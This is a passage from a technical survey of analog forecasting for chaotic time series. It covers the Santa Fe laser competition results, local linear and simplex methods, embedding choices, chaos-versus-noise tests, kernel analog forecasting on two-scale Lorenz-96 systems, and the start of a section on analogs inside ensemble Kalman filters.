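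The network predicted the timing of the next collapse well, but its output later became noisy. Smaller networks avoided the noise but missed the collapse. Wan submitted only the network's first 75 predictions and filled the last 25 places with a similar stretch of the training record, chosen by hand, so the winning neural entry ended with an analog forecast. This replacement cut the error from 0.055 to 0.027. Sauer's error was 0.077, so the replacement accounted for more than half of Wan's winning margin.

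Sauer matched lists of 16 successive readings and fitted a linear regression to the nearest ones. His lecture slides, *Attractor Reconstruction I* (Sauer, 2006), list the main ingredients of this approach. The regression uses tricube weights, which are proportional to (1 − (r/R)³)³ for an analog at distance r and fall to zero at the edge of the neighborhood, R. The record has only seven or eight readings per cycle, so even a closely matching past cycle may have its readings at different points of the oscillation. Fourier interpolation fills in values between the readings. Keeping only the leading principal components then removes directions that contain mostly noise and reduces the number of slopes to fit.

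Later researchers compared the two methods on other parts of the record, always without refitting Wan's network. Bontempi and Birattari (2000), in *A multi-step-ahead prediction method based on local dynamic properties*, list both sets of errors beside those of a local linear method that uses Sauer's 16 readings. For each prediction, this method chooses how many neighbors to use, from 4 to 12, by leave-one-out cross-validation. It tests each number by predicting each neighbor from the others, and keeps the number with the smallest error.

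| Readings predicted, counted from the end of the first 1,000 | Wan | Sauer | Cross-validated local method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| 1180–1280 | 0.065 | 0.174 | 0.028 |
| 2870–2970 | 0.487 | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| 3000–3100 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

Wan's first score is for the network without the added analog. Each method's error varies at least tenfold between segments, so the single segment used in the competition was a poor basis for ranking the methods. McNames (2000), in *Local Modeling Optimization for Time Series Prediction*, counts three wins for the local model in four later trials. Sauer won two of the three later segments in the table. Wan's own report adds a fourth, with an error of 0.16, which Sauer presumably beat.

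The cross-validated method has the lowest error on three of the four segments, but it was designed years after the competition, when the answers were public and Sauer's choice of 16 readings was available to copy. Its linear fit to 16 readings has 17 coefficients, too many for 12 neighbors to determine, so its results must depend on which of the many possible fits the regression produces.

A second competition, held in Leuven, Belgium, in 1998, gave clearer support to analog methods. Entrants received 2,000 values from a simulated chaotic circuit and had to predict the next 200. McNames, the winner, reports that local models took the first two places and that only local models predicted the first 80 steps accurately. McNames also warns that two competitions with one series each cannot show which kind of method is best.

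The laser record remains a common benchmark, though often for a much easier task than the original, and scores on the two are not comparable. *Approximate reservoir computing with a semiconductor laser for reducing energy consumption* (2026) trains on 3,000 readings, predicts one reading ahead, and counts any error below 0.1 as a success. Wan's network, trained on only 1,000 readings, had a one-step error of 0.0006 over the first 50 new readings and 0.023 over all 100.

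### Farmer and Sidorowich's error law

The local approach to such records was already established. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, proposed fitting a simple function to the successors of nearby delay-coordinate lists. They tested it on data from the Mackey–Glass equation, in which a variable responds to its own earlier value, and from two fluid experiments, on convection and on flow between rotating cylinders.

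They also estimated how the error depends on the catalog. Let p be the order of the fitted polynomial, so that p = 0 is the locally constant forecast, p = 1 the locally linear one, and p = 2 a local quadratic. For clean data and a smooth flow map, the typical error of a forecast made in one jump to lead time T is

error ≈ C · N^(−(p+1)/d) · e^((p+1)λT)

where C is a constant. The first factor follows from the distance to the nearest analogs, which is proportional to N^(−1/d). A polynomial of order p captures the flow map up to that order and leaves an error proportional to the distance raised to the power p + 1.

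For Lorenz-63, with d = 2.06, a tenfold larger catalog therefore reduces the error at a fixed short lead by a factor of about 3 with a constant fit, 9 with a linear fit and 29 with a quadratic one. In ten dimensions the factor for a linear fit is only 1.6.

A higher-order fit needs more analogs because it has more coefficients. With 4 lagged values, a linear fit has 5 coefficients and a quadratic has 15. With Sauer's 16 values, they have 17 and 153. In a 1,000-reading record, 153 neighbors would be such a large share that they would hardly be a local sample.

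The law also assumes that the map has no sharp bends and the data have no noise. Valete, Travieso and Bruno (2026), in *Chaos Gaussian Splatting*, tested a forecaster that combines a global polynomial with many local quadratics. On clean data from ten systems, most of whose maps have kinks, its median one-step error was 72 times lower than that of the better of two local methods, Farmer and Sidorowich's predictor and the S-map described below. This advantage mostly disappeared once measurement noise dominated, when the methods' errors were within a factor of 1.5 in 35 of 36 cases. On the laser record, the new method was no more accurate than the S-map.

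### One jump or many short steps

Jumping straight to the required lead time gives a direct forecast, and repeating a short step gives an iterated one. In the error law, iteration replaces the last factor:

error ≈ C · N^(−(p+1)/d) · e^(λT)

The two laws agree for a constant fit. For p = 1 or more, iteration reduces the error by a factor of e^(pλT), which for a linear fit is about 7 after two Lyapunov times. Over a long lead, the flow map stretches and folds, so its curvature grows faster than its slopes, and a polynomial fitted in one jump misses much of that curvature. Over a short step, the map is nearly linear, so the error from each step is small and grows at the ordinary Lyapunov rate.

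For a direct forecast of any order p, a catalog with ten times more data extends the horizon by ln(10)/(dλ), the same gain derived earlier for copied successors. Iterating the forecast multiplies this gain by p + 1. On Lorenz-63, if the data are clean, the gain rises from 1.2 time units to about 2.5 with iterated linear fits and 3.7 with iterated quadratic fits.

In an iterated forecast, a small systematic error in the one-step fit recurs at every step and can carry the forecast away from the recorded states, into regions with no good analogs. Wan's results with larger networks show that lower one-step error doesn't guarantee a better long forecast. Coarse data cause another problem. If a string of rounded readings at least as long as the delay list occurs twice with different continuations, an iterated forecast always continues it in the same way and may repeat a cycle forever. Smith points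 out that a direct forecast can jump over such a stretch.

Smith's long forecasts of the laser record show how iteration can fail. When each step copied the nearest neighbor's successor, the forecast was repeating one past stretch of the record within ten steps, and it collapsed two cycles late. A smooth nonlinear fit to 32 neighbors followed the growing oscillations well but never collapsed, partly because two collapses carry little weight among so many ordinary cycles.

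In direct forecasts four readings ahead, the nearest-neighbor forecast was within one brightness unit of the actual value about 40 percent of the time, less often than any of the local fits. But it made slightly fewer very large errors, perhaps because a copied value always stays within the recorded range. The best fit was nonlinear, a local quadratic was almost as good, and the local linear fit was much worse.

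### Simplex projection and the S-map

George Sugihara and Robert May published a simpler method in 1990, simplex projection, and applied it to records of measles, chickenpox and marine phytoplankton. With m lagged values, it takes these steps:

1. Find the m + 1 past lists nearest to the present one, at distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_(m+1).
2. Give the k-th list the weight w_k = exp(−r_k/r₁).
3. Divide the weighted sum of the successors by the sum of the weights.

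The name comes from the simplex, the shape whose m + 1 corners are the neighbors. For example, three neighbors at distances 1, 1.5 and 2 get 51, 31 and 19 percent of the weight. Because the weights depend only on ratios of distances, they need no separate bandwidth. If the nearest list matches exactly, r₁ is zero and the formula fails, so the forecaster needs an extra rule, such as using only the exact matches. Exact matches can easily occur with whole-number readings like the laser's.

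Simplex projection is a locally constant forecast and has the same bias toward ordinary states. Its only important setting is the number of lags, m, so it is a convenient way to choose m before trying a more elaborate method.

Sugihara's S-map, introduced in 1994, is a locally linear forecast that uses the whole catalog. Each past list gets the weight

w_k = exp(−θ r_k/r̄)

where r̄ is the average distance from the present list to all the past ones. The forecaster fits an intercept and m slopes by weighted least squares, applies them to the present list, and repeats the fit for every forecast.

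The parameter θ controls how local the fit is. At θ = 0, all past lists have equal weight, and the S-map is an ordinary linear autoregression with the same slopes everywhere. At θ = 5, a list at one tenth of the average distance has 90 times the weight of one at the average distance. If θ is very large, too few lists have appreciable weight to determine the slopes, and the regression becomes unstable, as described earlier for nearly flat sets of analogs.

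Comparing forecasts at different values of θ tests for nonlinearity. If the error on held-out data is clearly lower at some positive θ than at zero, the dynamics probably depend on the state in a way that one set of slopes cannot capture. This does not establish chaos, because many nonlinear systems are not chaotic.

### Choosing the delay and the number of lagged values

The embedding theorem requires more than 2d lagged values, where d is the attractor's dimension. Popovich estimates the laser's dimension at 2.01, so five values would be enough in principle. Smith used 4, Sauer 16, and the entrant with the tracing paper 21. The theorem assumes perfect readings and does not determine which lagged values give the best forecast from a short, noisy record.

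With too few lagged values, different states can have the same list of values. Their successors then differ, and a larger catalog does not help because the forecaster cannot tell which successors apply. The method of false nearest neighbors tests for this by adding lagged values one at a time and counting how many neighbors move far apart each time, until few do.

With too many values, the list reaches so far back that the oldest readings have little bearing on the future. Two states that match well now may look far apart because their older readings differ, so the search misses good analogs. A linear fit also has more slopes to estimate. With noisy data, though, extra values can help by averaging out some of the error in individual readings.

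The delay τ needs a similar compromise. Common choices are the first zero of the autocorrelation and the first minimum of the mutual information between x(t) and x(t − τ), which measures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. For the laser, Smith compared four values spaced one reading apart, which cover about half a cycle, with four values spaced four readings apart, which cover nearly two cycles. The short spacing produced more very accurate forecasts but also more very bad ones. It worked better when the oscillations were large and irregular, while the long spacing worked better when they were small. Switching between the two according to the present state gave lower errors overall than using either alone.

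*A new method for choosing parameters in delay reconstruction-based forecast strategies* (2015) proposes choosing both settings by how much information the delay list carries about the value to be predicted. On the laser record, settings with more information generally had lower analog forecast errors. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) argues that forecasts from fewer lags than a full embedding requires can be as good or better. This is consistent with the theorem, because a forecaster who wants only the next few values of one variable can tolerate some confusion between states if shorter lists give closer analogs.

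The most direct way to choose settings is to try several and keep those with the lowest forecast error on data outside the catalog, at the lead time of interest. McNames does this with leave-one-out cross-validation, adjusting one setting at a time until the error stops falling. For both the Lorenz system and the laser, the cross-validation error agreed with the error on 4,000 later points. With a finely sampled record, cross-validation also needs a Theiler window.

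### Telling chaos from noise

Sugihara and May also used forecasts to test whether an irregular record comes from chaos or from noise. They plotted the correlation between predicted and observed values against lead time. In a chaotic system, the correlation starts high and falls as errors grow. If the record is a regular cycle plus independent measurement errors, the correlation is about the same at every lead time.

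However, a falling curve is not enough to identify chaos, because forecast skill also decays smoothly in some systems that aren't chaotic. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random number, for example, the best possible forecast has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome one step ahead, 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten.

The shape of the decay offers some evidence about whether the system is chaotic, because errors in a chaotic system should at first grow exponentially. But *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* shows that variation in local growth rates, together with saturation, often hides the exponential stage, so failing to find it does not rule out chaos.

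The best number of neighbors is another clue to the kind of process that produced the data. According to *Local optimal prediction exploiting strangeness*, it should be close to the system's dimension for clean deterministic data and as large as possible for linear noise. It should fall between these extremes for both noisy chaos and nonlinear random processes, so it cannot separate the two cases that most often matter with real measurements.

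Surrogate data, such as the scrambled copies described earlier, provide a baseline for these comparisons. Each surrogate keeps the strength of each frequency in the record, and therefore its autocorrelation, but has randomized phases, which removes any other structure in time. The forecaster forecasts many surrogates in the same way as the record and compares the errors. With 19 surrogates, a record from the same kind of process would have the lowest error of the 20 series only one time in 20.

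On a 10,093-reading version of the laser record, Popovich found that randomizing the phases raised the analog forecast error by a factor of 3.9. The same randomization barely changed the error for slowly wandering random noise, even though the noise had an apparent dimension of only about 1.4. The laser's factor is much smaller than the 17 for Lorenz-63, possibly because the laser's oscillation is fairly regular. Popovich notes that phase-randomized copies of strongly periodic signals remain easy to predict.

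The result rules out linear Gaussian noise as an explanation for the laser record, but it does not prove chaos. The test would give the same result for a noisy nonlinear oscillator, or even for linear noise that the sensor had squared, as it squares the laser's electric field. Surrogates that also preserve the distribution of values make a rejection caused only by squaring less likely.

Smith doubted that the original 1,000 readings showed chaos, because forecasts worked so well until the collapse. When Smith lined up 11 stretches of the continuation at readings of 255, the oscillations stayed in step through the collapse. A simple growing oscillation with occasional resets might explain most of the record. Smith suggested shuffling the stretches between collapses to test whether anything carries over from one growth phase to the next. Shuffling would keep most of the record's statistics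 but destroy any long-term determinism.

### Drawing one successor at random

When noise is part of the system itself, the average of the successors may be the best single forecast, but it is much smoother than the system's actual behavior, and at long lead times it settles to a constant. An engineer who needs plausible wind records to test a power grid, or an astronomer filling a gap in observations, wants a series that varies as the real one does.

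Paparella, Provenzale and colleagues (1997), in *Local random analogue prediction of nonlinear processes*, replace the average with a random draw. Their method finds the K past delay lists nearest to the present one and picks one of them with probability inversely proportional to its distance. The predicted next value is the present value plus the change that followed the chosen list. The method then updates the delay list and repeats. Running it many times gives an ensemble of possible futures.

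A single random draw, like a single analog, is less accurate than an average, but the simulated series keeps much of the system's variability.

Paparella and colleagues tested the method on a random process with intermittent bursts, using 4,096 values, one lag and five neighbors. The simulated series had nearly the same distribution of values and the same strength at each frequency as the original. When they used a random model of sunspot numbers, the 11-year spectral peak was too low and too broad, typically with 40 to 80 percent of the correct power. They also obtained realistic variability from only 800 observations of a quasar, a bright and variable galactic nucleus. With so few data, the simulation sometimes reached regions with no close analogs, so they had to back up five steps and draw again.

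The simulated series cannot contain events much more extreme than those in the catalog, but they can serve as surrogates that, unlike phase-randomized ones, preserve local nonlinear structure as well as randomness. Paparella and colleagues argue that if a test for chaos cannot distinguish the real record from a set of these series, a finding of chaos is questionable.

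## Kernel analog forecasting of slow variables in two-scale systems

Some of the apparent noise in a record comes from fast, small motions that the forecaster has not measured. Gusts and individual clouds, for example, affect a weather system without appearing on a weather map. The two-scale Lorenz-96 model is a common test bed for this problem. It couples each variable X_n of the ring to its own group of fast variables y_(k,n):

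dX_n/dt = X_(n−1)(X_(n+1) − X_(n−2)) − X_n + F − (hc/b) Σ_k y_(k,n)

dy_(k,n)/dt = c·[b·(y_(k−1,n) − y_(k+2,n))·y_(k+1,n) − y_(k,n) + (h/b) X_n]

The X variables are slow. The y variables follow similar equations but are about c times faster and b times smaller, and h sets the strength of the coupling. The groups of y variables join end to end to form a single ring.

### Mediocre analogs and the effective dimension

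Cecconi and colleagues measured how rare analogs are in this model with 5 slow variables and 10 fast variables per slow one, 55 in all. They set F = 10, h = 1 and c = 10, and tried b = 20, 50 and 100. They compared 1,000 reference states with 10 million others using all 55 variables, as a forecaster would if they did not know which were slow.

For very close matches, the fraction of states within a distance ε was proportional to about ε^9.8, so the attractor's dimension is nearly 10. At distances above roughly 1/b of the attractor's size, the exponent, called an effective dimension, was only about 3.1. The fast variables are so small that they hardly affect distances this large, so only the slow ones have to match.

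A match ten times closer is about 1,300 times rarer above the crossover and about 6 billion times rarer below it. A forecaster who tries to match the fast variables needs a far larger catalog, and gains little if only the slow variables matter.

Mediocre analogs also stay useful for longer than one would expect from the largest Lyapunov exponent. Tiny errors grow at that rate, which the fast variables set. Once the errors in the fast variables saturate, the remaining error grows at the pace of the slow ones. Cecconi and colleagues cite earlier work that puts this slower rate at about λ/c, a tenth of λ here. They counted analogs in this model but ran no forecasts, so their experiment shows that usable analogs exist but not how accurate the resulting forecasts would be.

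### The best forecast when part of the state is hidden

Forecasts are also uncertain when the records contain only the slow variables, because two moments with identical slow variables can have different fast ones, and therefore different futures. This uncertainty remains however long the catalog is.

Let x be what the forecaster observes and f the value to predict at some lead time. For any forecast g that uses only x,

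average of (f − g)² given x = variance of f given x + (mean of f given x − g)²

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the mean squared error is smallest when g equals the conditional expectation, the mean of f given x. It averages the futures of all the states on the attractor that look like x, weighting each by how often the system visits it. If x is the complete state of a deterministic system, there is only one possible future, so the conditional expectation is an exact forecast.

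Kernel analog forecasting estimates the conditional expectation from a catalog. Zhao and Giannakis introduced it in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*. In *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Kernel Analog Techniques*, Alexander and Giannakis (2019) proved that the estimate converges to the conditional expectation as the catalog grows.

### The algorithm

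Suppose the catalog holds observed states x_1 to x_N, and f_n is the value of the variable of interest one lead time after x_n. Burov, Giannakis and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Analog Forecasting*, give a version with these steps:

1. Describe each moment by the observed variables, adding delay coordinates if those variables leave out too much.
2. Compute a Gaussian similarity between every pair of catalog states, with a bandwidth that widens where states are sparse.
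3. Normalize the resulting N × N matrix so that every row and every column averages 1. Call its entries k(x_m, x_n).
4. Divide the matrix by N and find its leading eigenvectors φ_0, φ_1 and so on, with eigenvalues κ_0 ≥ κ_1 ≥ … Scale each eigenvector so that its squared entries average 1.
5. Regress the future values on the first ℓ eigenvectors. Since the eigenvectors are orthogonal, each coefficient is a simple average: c_j = (1/N) Σ_n φ_j(x_n) f_n.
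6. Extend each eigenvector to the present state x: φ_j(x) = (1/(Nκ_j)) Σ_n k(x, x_n) φ_j(x_n).
7. Add up c_j φ_j(x) over the first ℓ eigenvectors. The sum is the forecast, Z(x).

An eigenvector assigns one number to each catalog state, so it is a function defined on the catalog. Step 6, the Nyström extension, extends that function to states outside the catalog. The forecaster chooses ℓ separately for each lead time by testing on data outside the catalog. Burov and colleagues' bandwidth formula, as printed, narrows the bandwidth where states are sparse, but the eigenfunctions they report correspond to a version that widens it there.

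The normalization makes the first eigenfunction constant, with eigenvalue 1. The leading eigenfunctions change little between neighboring states, while later ones oscillate more and more, like the harmonics of a vibrating string. ℓ therefore controls how much detail the forecast can contain.

A point moving around a circle at a steady speed gives a simple example. Its state is an angle θ, and the variable to predict is cos θ. If the catalog covers the circle evenly, the first three eigenfunctions are a constant and multiples of cos θ and sin θ. After the point has moved through an angle α, the variable equals

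cos(θ + α) = cos α · cos θ − sin α · sin θ

This is an exact combination of the three eigenfunctions. The regression finds the coefficients from the catalog, and the forecast is exact at every lead time.

A plain kernel-weighted average of successors, like the Gaussian-weighted forecasts on Lorenz-63, does worse here. If the kernel has a standard deviation of 35 degrees, the average mixes successors from both sides of θ and predicts 0.83 cos(θ + α). It is 17 percent too small even at a lead time of zero. More generally, if the normalized kernel supplies the weights, the plain average equals

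Σ_j κ_j c_j φ_j(x)

summed over all the eigenfunctions. It shrinks each component by an eigenvalue, which is below 1 for everything except the constant. Kernel analog forecasting keeps the first ℓ components at full strength and drops the rest. Narrowing the kernel also reduces the shrinkage, but then the plain average draws on fewer successors and lets in more noise.

The kernel analog forecast is still a weighted sum of successors, but some weights can be negative, as in a constructed analog, so the forecast can fall outside the recorded range. It can also overfit. Zhao and Giannakis show that adding eigenfunctions never increases the error on the catalog itself but may increase the error on new data. The method is also computationally demanding, because a catalog of 40,000 states gives a matrix with 1.6 billion entries.

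### Why the forecast converges, and why it flattens

The proof of convergence takes two limits in turn. As N grows, ergodicity makes each average in step 5 approach the true average over the attractor. As ℓ then grows, combinations of eigenfunctions can approximate any function of x with a finite mean square. The regression therefore approaches the function of x with the smallest mean squared error, which is the conditional expectation. A plain average generally converges to this limit only if the forecaster keeps narrowing the bandwidth as the catalog grows.

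Alexander and Giannakis express the step into the future through the Koopman operator, which Bernard Koopman introduced in 1931. Where the flow map acts on a state, the Koopman operator, U, acts on a function of the state and returns the value that the function will have later:

Uf(state) = f(Φᵗ(state))

The Koopman operator is linear even when the dynamics are not, because the future value of a sum is the sum of the future values. The proof can therefore treat forecasting as a projection, as in ordinary regression. The algorithm applies the operator by shifting the record of f by one lead time. Unlike many other Koopman methods, kernel analog forecasting does not require the operator's eigenvalues, which are difficult to compute for chaotic systems.

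The theorem does not give the catalog size needed for a particular accuracy. Return times still limit the method, since a kernel can't supply information about parts of the attractor that the record doesn't cover.

As the lead time grows, the future of a mixing system becomes uncorrelated with anything observable now. All the coefficients except c_0 then tend to zero, while c_0 tends to the long-run mean. The forecast therefore flattens to climatology, and the best ℓ falls to 1. The forecast for the point on the circle never flattens, because the point's future phase stays correlated with its current phase.

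### Estimating the uncertainty

The forecaster can estimate the uncertainty by running the regression a second time. The forecaster first computes the forecast for every catalog state and squares its error, (f_n − Z(x_n))². These squared errors then replace f_n as the quantity to predict, with ℓ chosen separately. The result, V(x), estimates the conditional variance, and Burov and colleagues use it to draw a band of two standard deviations on either side of the forecast.

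Unlike the spread of an ordinary analog ensemble, which measures how far the successors lie from one another, V(x) measures how far outcomes lie from the forecast, so it also includes errors from oversmoothing. V(x) will be too small if the forecast overfits the catalog, a risk that Zhao and Giannakis point out for a similar estimate. It can also be negative, because the weights can be negative. Burov and colleagues take its absolute value, which keeps the band defined but has no statistical justification.

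Alexander and Giannakis tested the error estimate on Lorenz-63, using 64,000 catalog states 0.01 time units apart and another 64,000 for testing. They forecast from the full state with 3,000 eigenfunctions, and from x alone with 1,000. In both cases, the estimated error agreed with the actual root-mean-square error over the test set. This supports the estimate on average, but does not show that the band is right for each state.

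### What adapted kernels gained over a single analog

Zhao and Giannakis also designed a kernel for slow variables, the cone kernel. It compares the direction from one state to another with the directions in which the two states are moving, and reduces the distance between them if the directions line up. At their usual setting, the squared distance between two states separated exactly along the direction of motion is 200 times smaller than between two states equally far apart at right angles to it. The kernel therefore averages mostly along the path. This smooths out fast variables, which change a lot along the path, and preserves slow ones.

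The first test used a six-variable model of the jet stream, which switches irregularly between flowing freely and being blocked by mountains. The catalog held 10,000 daily states and the test set 5,000. In one sample forecast, the nearest analog by ordinary distance followed the true trajectory for about 360 days. The nearest analog by the cone kernel followed it for about 480 days, and a kernel-weighted ensemble did so for at least that long. Across the test set, the ensemble had lower average errors than the single analogs at lead times beyond about 60 days.

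This ensemble used Laplacian pyramids instead of eigenfunctions. Laplacian pyramids smooth the successors with a wide kernel, then repeatedly smooth the residual with narrower kernels and add the results. A constructed analog did worse than the single analogs, probably because it combined states from very different parts of the attractor.

When only two of the six variables were observed, every method became much less accurate. Matching 22 successive daily values of those two variables restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

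The second test used sea-surface temperatures in the North Pacific from a climate model, with 400 years for the catalog and 400 for testing. Each state contained 24 monthly maps of 6,671 points, or 160,104 numbers. Zhao and Giannakis forecast two slow patterns, both eigenfunctions of the cone kernel. One resembles the Pacific decadal oscillation, a slow warming and cooling of the North Pacific, and the other is related to El Niño.

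For the decadal pattern, the correlation between forecast and outcome stayed above 0.5 for 32 months with the eigenfunction method, 30 with Laplacian pyramids, and 25 with persistence. For the El Niño pattern, it stayed above 0.5 for 22 months with the kernel forecasts and 9 with persistence. Forecasts from a single analog never beat persistence on the decadal pattern, and beat it on the El Niño pattern only after about 10 months. Their main weakness was a poor match at the start.

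When the catalog came from a version of the climate model with a coarser atmosphere than the version that produced the test data, the kernel forecast of the decadal pattern still remained skillful for 30 months, compared with 24 for persistence. A moderate error in the catalog's dynamics therefore reduced forecast skill only slightly.

These lead times are less impressive than they look because each value of a pattern depends on two years of maps. At any lead below 24 months, the forecaster has already seen part of the data that determine the outcome. This overlap also helps persistence forecasts, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the lead times. Both patterns are also smooth under the kernel that forecasts them, an advantage that the temperature at a single place would not have.

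### Fast variables that average out

Burov and colleagues tested kernel analog forecasting on systems where theory predicts how the slow variables should behave on their own. The parameter η measures the separation of scales, which is wide when η is small and absent when η = 1. The catalogs held 40,000 states 0.05 time units apart, or 2,000 time units of data.

In the averaging case, the fast variables run through their typical behavior long before the slow ones change much. The combined effect of the fast variables therefore depends approximately on the slow variables alone, so the slow variables nearly obey a closed set of deterministic equations. The test system was a two-scale Lorenz-96 ring with nine slow variables, eight fast variables for each slow one, and η = 1/128. The forecasts used observations of all nine slow variables to predict one of them.

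The forcing F determined how predictable the ring was. At F = 5 the slow variables were periodic, and the forecast stayed in phase for the whole 350-time-unit test, using about nine eigenfunctions. At F = 6.9 they were quasi-periodic, a combination of regular oscillations that never exactly repeats. With about 50 eigenfunctions, the forecast followed them over the same time, with small errors mainly at the peaks and troughs. Burov and colleagues made sure the catalog and the test data came from the same part of the attractor, because the system occasionally switches to another part and long forecasts then fail. At F = 10 the slow variables were chaotic, and the forecast was accurate for only about 1 time unit and flat by about 11.

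They compared these results with a hybrid model that combined the known slow equations with a fitted curve for the average effect of the fast variables. The fit used 500 of roughly 30,000 recorded pairs of slow variables and fast-variable effects. The analog forecast was more accurate in the periodic and quasi-periodic cases, probably because small errors in the fitted curve shift the hybrid's phase a little on every cycle. In the chaotic case, the hybrid was more accurate at short leads. Both forecasts started from the same nine slow variables, so chaos alone can't explain the analog forecast's early failure. A catalog of 2,000 time units was probably too short to contain close analogs.

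Adding the combined effect of the fast variables to the analog forecaster's inputs made little difference, as the theory predicts, because the slow variables already determine that effect on average.

### Fast variables that act like noise

In the other case, homogenization, the fast variables push the slow one strongly, but the pushes average to zero. They add up like the steps of a random walk, so the slow variable behaves as if random noise were driving it. Burov and colleagues used the equation

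dx/dt = x − x³ + (4/(90η)) y₂

where y₂ is the second variable of a Lorenz-63 system running 1/η² times faster than usual. Without the last term, x would settle at −1 or 1. They set η to 0.001, so the Lorenz system ran a million times faster, and forecast x from its own record.

Starting from x = −1.10, the forecast followed the average of 10,000 simulated paths of the limiting random equation rather than the actual path of x, and its variance matched that of the simulated paths. The forecast eventually flattened at 0, halfway between the two resting points, and the root-mean-square error leveled off by a lead time of about 50. The uncertainty grew faster from x = 0, where a small push determines which way x goes, than from x = −1.10.

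This system also provides a check on the eigenfunctions, because theory gives them exactly in the limit:

φ_j(x) ∝ cos(jπP(x))

where P(x) is the fraction of time that the system spends below x. The eigenfunction for j = 1 falls steadily from one side to the other, so it mainly records which resting point x is near. Six eigenfunctions computed from the data agreed closely with the theory.

### No separation of scales

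With η = 1, the slow variables no longer approximately determine their own future, even statistically, and their past contains information that their present values lack. The results with and without separation were:

| System | Observed | η | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 9 slow variables | 1/128 | Accurate to about 1 time unit, flat by 11 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 9 slow variables | 1 | Out of phase by 1 time unit, flat by 6 |
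| Driven x equation | x | 0.001 | Follows the mean of the possible paths |
| Driven x equation | x | 1 | Poor even at very short leads |
| Driven x equation | x and the forcing term | 1 | Very accurate to about 3 time units |

Observing the forcing helped greatly in the last case because the Lorenz system changed slowly enough that the current forcing was informative about the forcing at the next few steps. The pair of observations leaves out two of the three Lorenz variables, so delay coordinates might have extended the forecast further.

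Burov and colleagues write that the two-standard-deviation bands always contained the true value in all their systems. If the errors were Gaussian and the bands the right width, about 5 percent of outcomes should fall outside, so the bands may be somewhat too wide. They show sample forecasts but don't count the misses.

A final experiment, which again uses the periodic Lorenz-96 ring, shows how a single analog can fail when part of the state is hidden. Only one slow variable was observed, and forecasts started from two present values just 0.006 apart. The two moments were a whole number of periods apart, so their true futures were nearly the same. The nearest-analog forecast was accurate from one and badly wrong from the other, because the variable passes through the same value at different points in its cycle. The kernel forecasts were nearly identical and moderately accurate. They averaged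 the possible continuations, which gives the smallest squared error but may match none of them. A forecaster who wants a realistic path would do better to add delay coordinates.

### Unresolved scales in an analog ensemble

In the stochastic Lorenz-63 model of Platzer and Chapron, the effect of the random terms representing small-scale motions varied over the attractor. Much of this variation comes from the noise in the equation for y, whose strength is proportional to |ρ − z|. In their setup, the noise strength is 5.7 at z = 10 and 0.95 at z = 25, so unresolved motions scatter the ensemble much more when z is low.

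A larger catalog reduces the initial mismatch between the analogs and the current state, but not the scatter from unresolved scales. Platzer and Chapron roughly equate 0.08 time units with six hours of weather, so their full catalog is equivalent to 60 years of records. A weather forecaster also has to match the season, and so would need about 180 years of records to have as many candidate analogs. Both sources of spread will usually matter in weather forecasting.

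The random terms in their model have no memory, so past observations can't help predict them. Real small-scale motions persist for a while, so delay coordinates may recover some of their effect. Platzer and Chapron point out that separating the two sources of spread would hardly be feasible in a realistic model, where large and small scales have no clear boundary.

### Analogs of recent errors

Candañedo (2026), in *LISA*, applies kernel averaging to a forecaster's errors. The method first learns eigenfunctions of a delay-coordinate kernel from a training record, along with a regression that predicts the next value from them, and then keeps both fixed. At forecast time, it computes the errors that the fixed forecaster would have made on a stretch of recent data and uses them to correct the new forecast. In the ALSA variant, the correction is a kernel-weighted average of the errors made in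 similar recent situations. The main version, LISA, fits a Gaussian process to the errors.

The three standard ways of combining analogs do not remove the wrong-dynamics term D, but recent errors contain direct evidence of it. Candañedo trained the forecaster on Lorenz-63 with the usual parameters and tested it with σ = 16, ρ = 50 and β = 3. Using longer stretches of recent data brought the forecasts closer to the new attractor. ALSA improved most when the stretch was about 16 times as long as the delay window.

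Using a longer stretch of recent data did not always reduce errors. On the Rössler system, another three-variable chaotic model, errors rose at intermediate lengths and then fell again, perhaps because a moderate stretch contains misleading analogs. On hourly electricity demand in US counties, ALSA kept improving as the stretch grew, while LISA sometimes got worse at the longest lengths. A transformer network trained on the same record was more accurate in the first hours but had a larger total error over 120 hours.

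Candañedo's comparison on the altered Lorenz system lacks an important baseline, a forecast that uses analogs from the recent data alone. This forecast was possible because the recent data came from the new system. Without it, it is unclear how much the eigenfunctions learned from the old system contributed.

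## Noisy and incomplete observations: analogs inside a Kalman filter

An analog search starts from the present state, but a forecaster usually has only noisy measurements of part of it. If measurements of all three Lorenz-63 variables have independent errors with variance 2, the measured state is typically about 2.4 away from the true one, roughly ten times the distance to the nearest of 10,000 analogs. A larger catalog cannot remove that error. If the instruments record only x, delay coordinates can replace the missing variables, but every delayed value has its own error.

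Weather centers handle noisy and incomplete observations with data assimilation, which combines each new observation with a forecast based on earlier ones. The forecast normally comes from running a model many times. *Combining analog method and ensemble data assimilation* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2015) replaced those runs with analog forecasts.

### The ensemble Kalman filter and the particle filter

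Data assimilation describes a system with two equations:

x(t) = M(x(t − 1)) + η(t)

y(t) = Hx(t) + ε(t)

The model M advances the state to the next time, with error η. The matrix H picks out the observed variables, and ε is measurement noise with covariance R.

The ensemble Kalman filter represents the uncertainty about the state by an ensemble. It advances every member with the model, computes the covariance P of the results, and moves each member toward the new observation. The size of the move depends on the Kalman gain:

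G = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹

Suppose an ensemble forecasts x = 4 and y = 7, with variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 1.5. A measurement of x with noise variance 2 gives 5.5. The gain for x is 1/(1 + 2), or one third, so the estimate of x rises by a third of the gap between forecast and measurement, to 4.5. The gain for y is 1.5/(1 + 2), or one half, so the estimate of y rises by half of that gap, to 7.75. The filter can correct y without a measurement of it because the ensemble shows how errors in y vary with errors in x.

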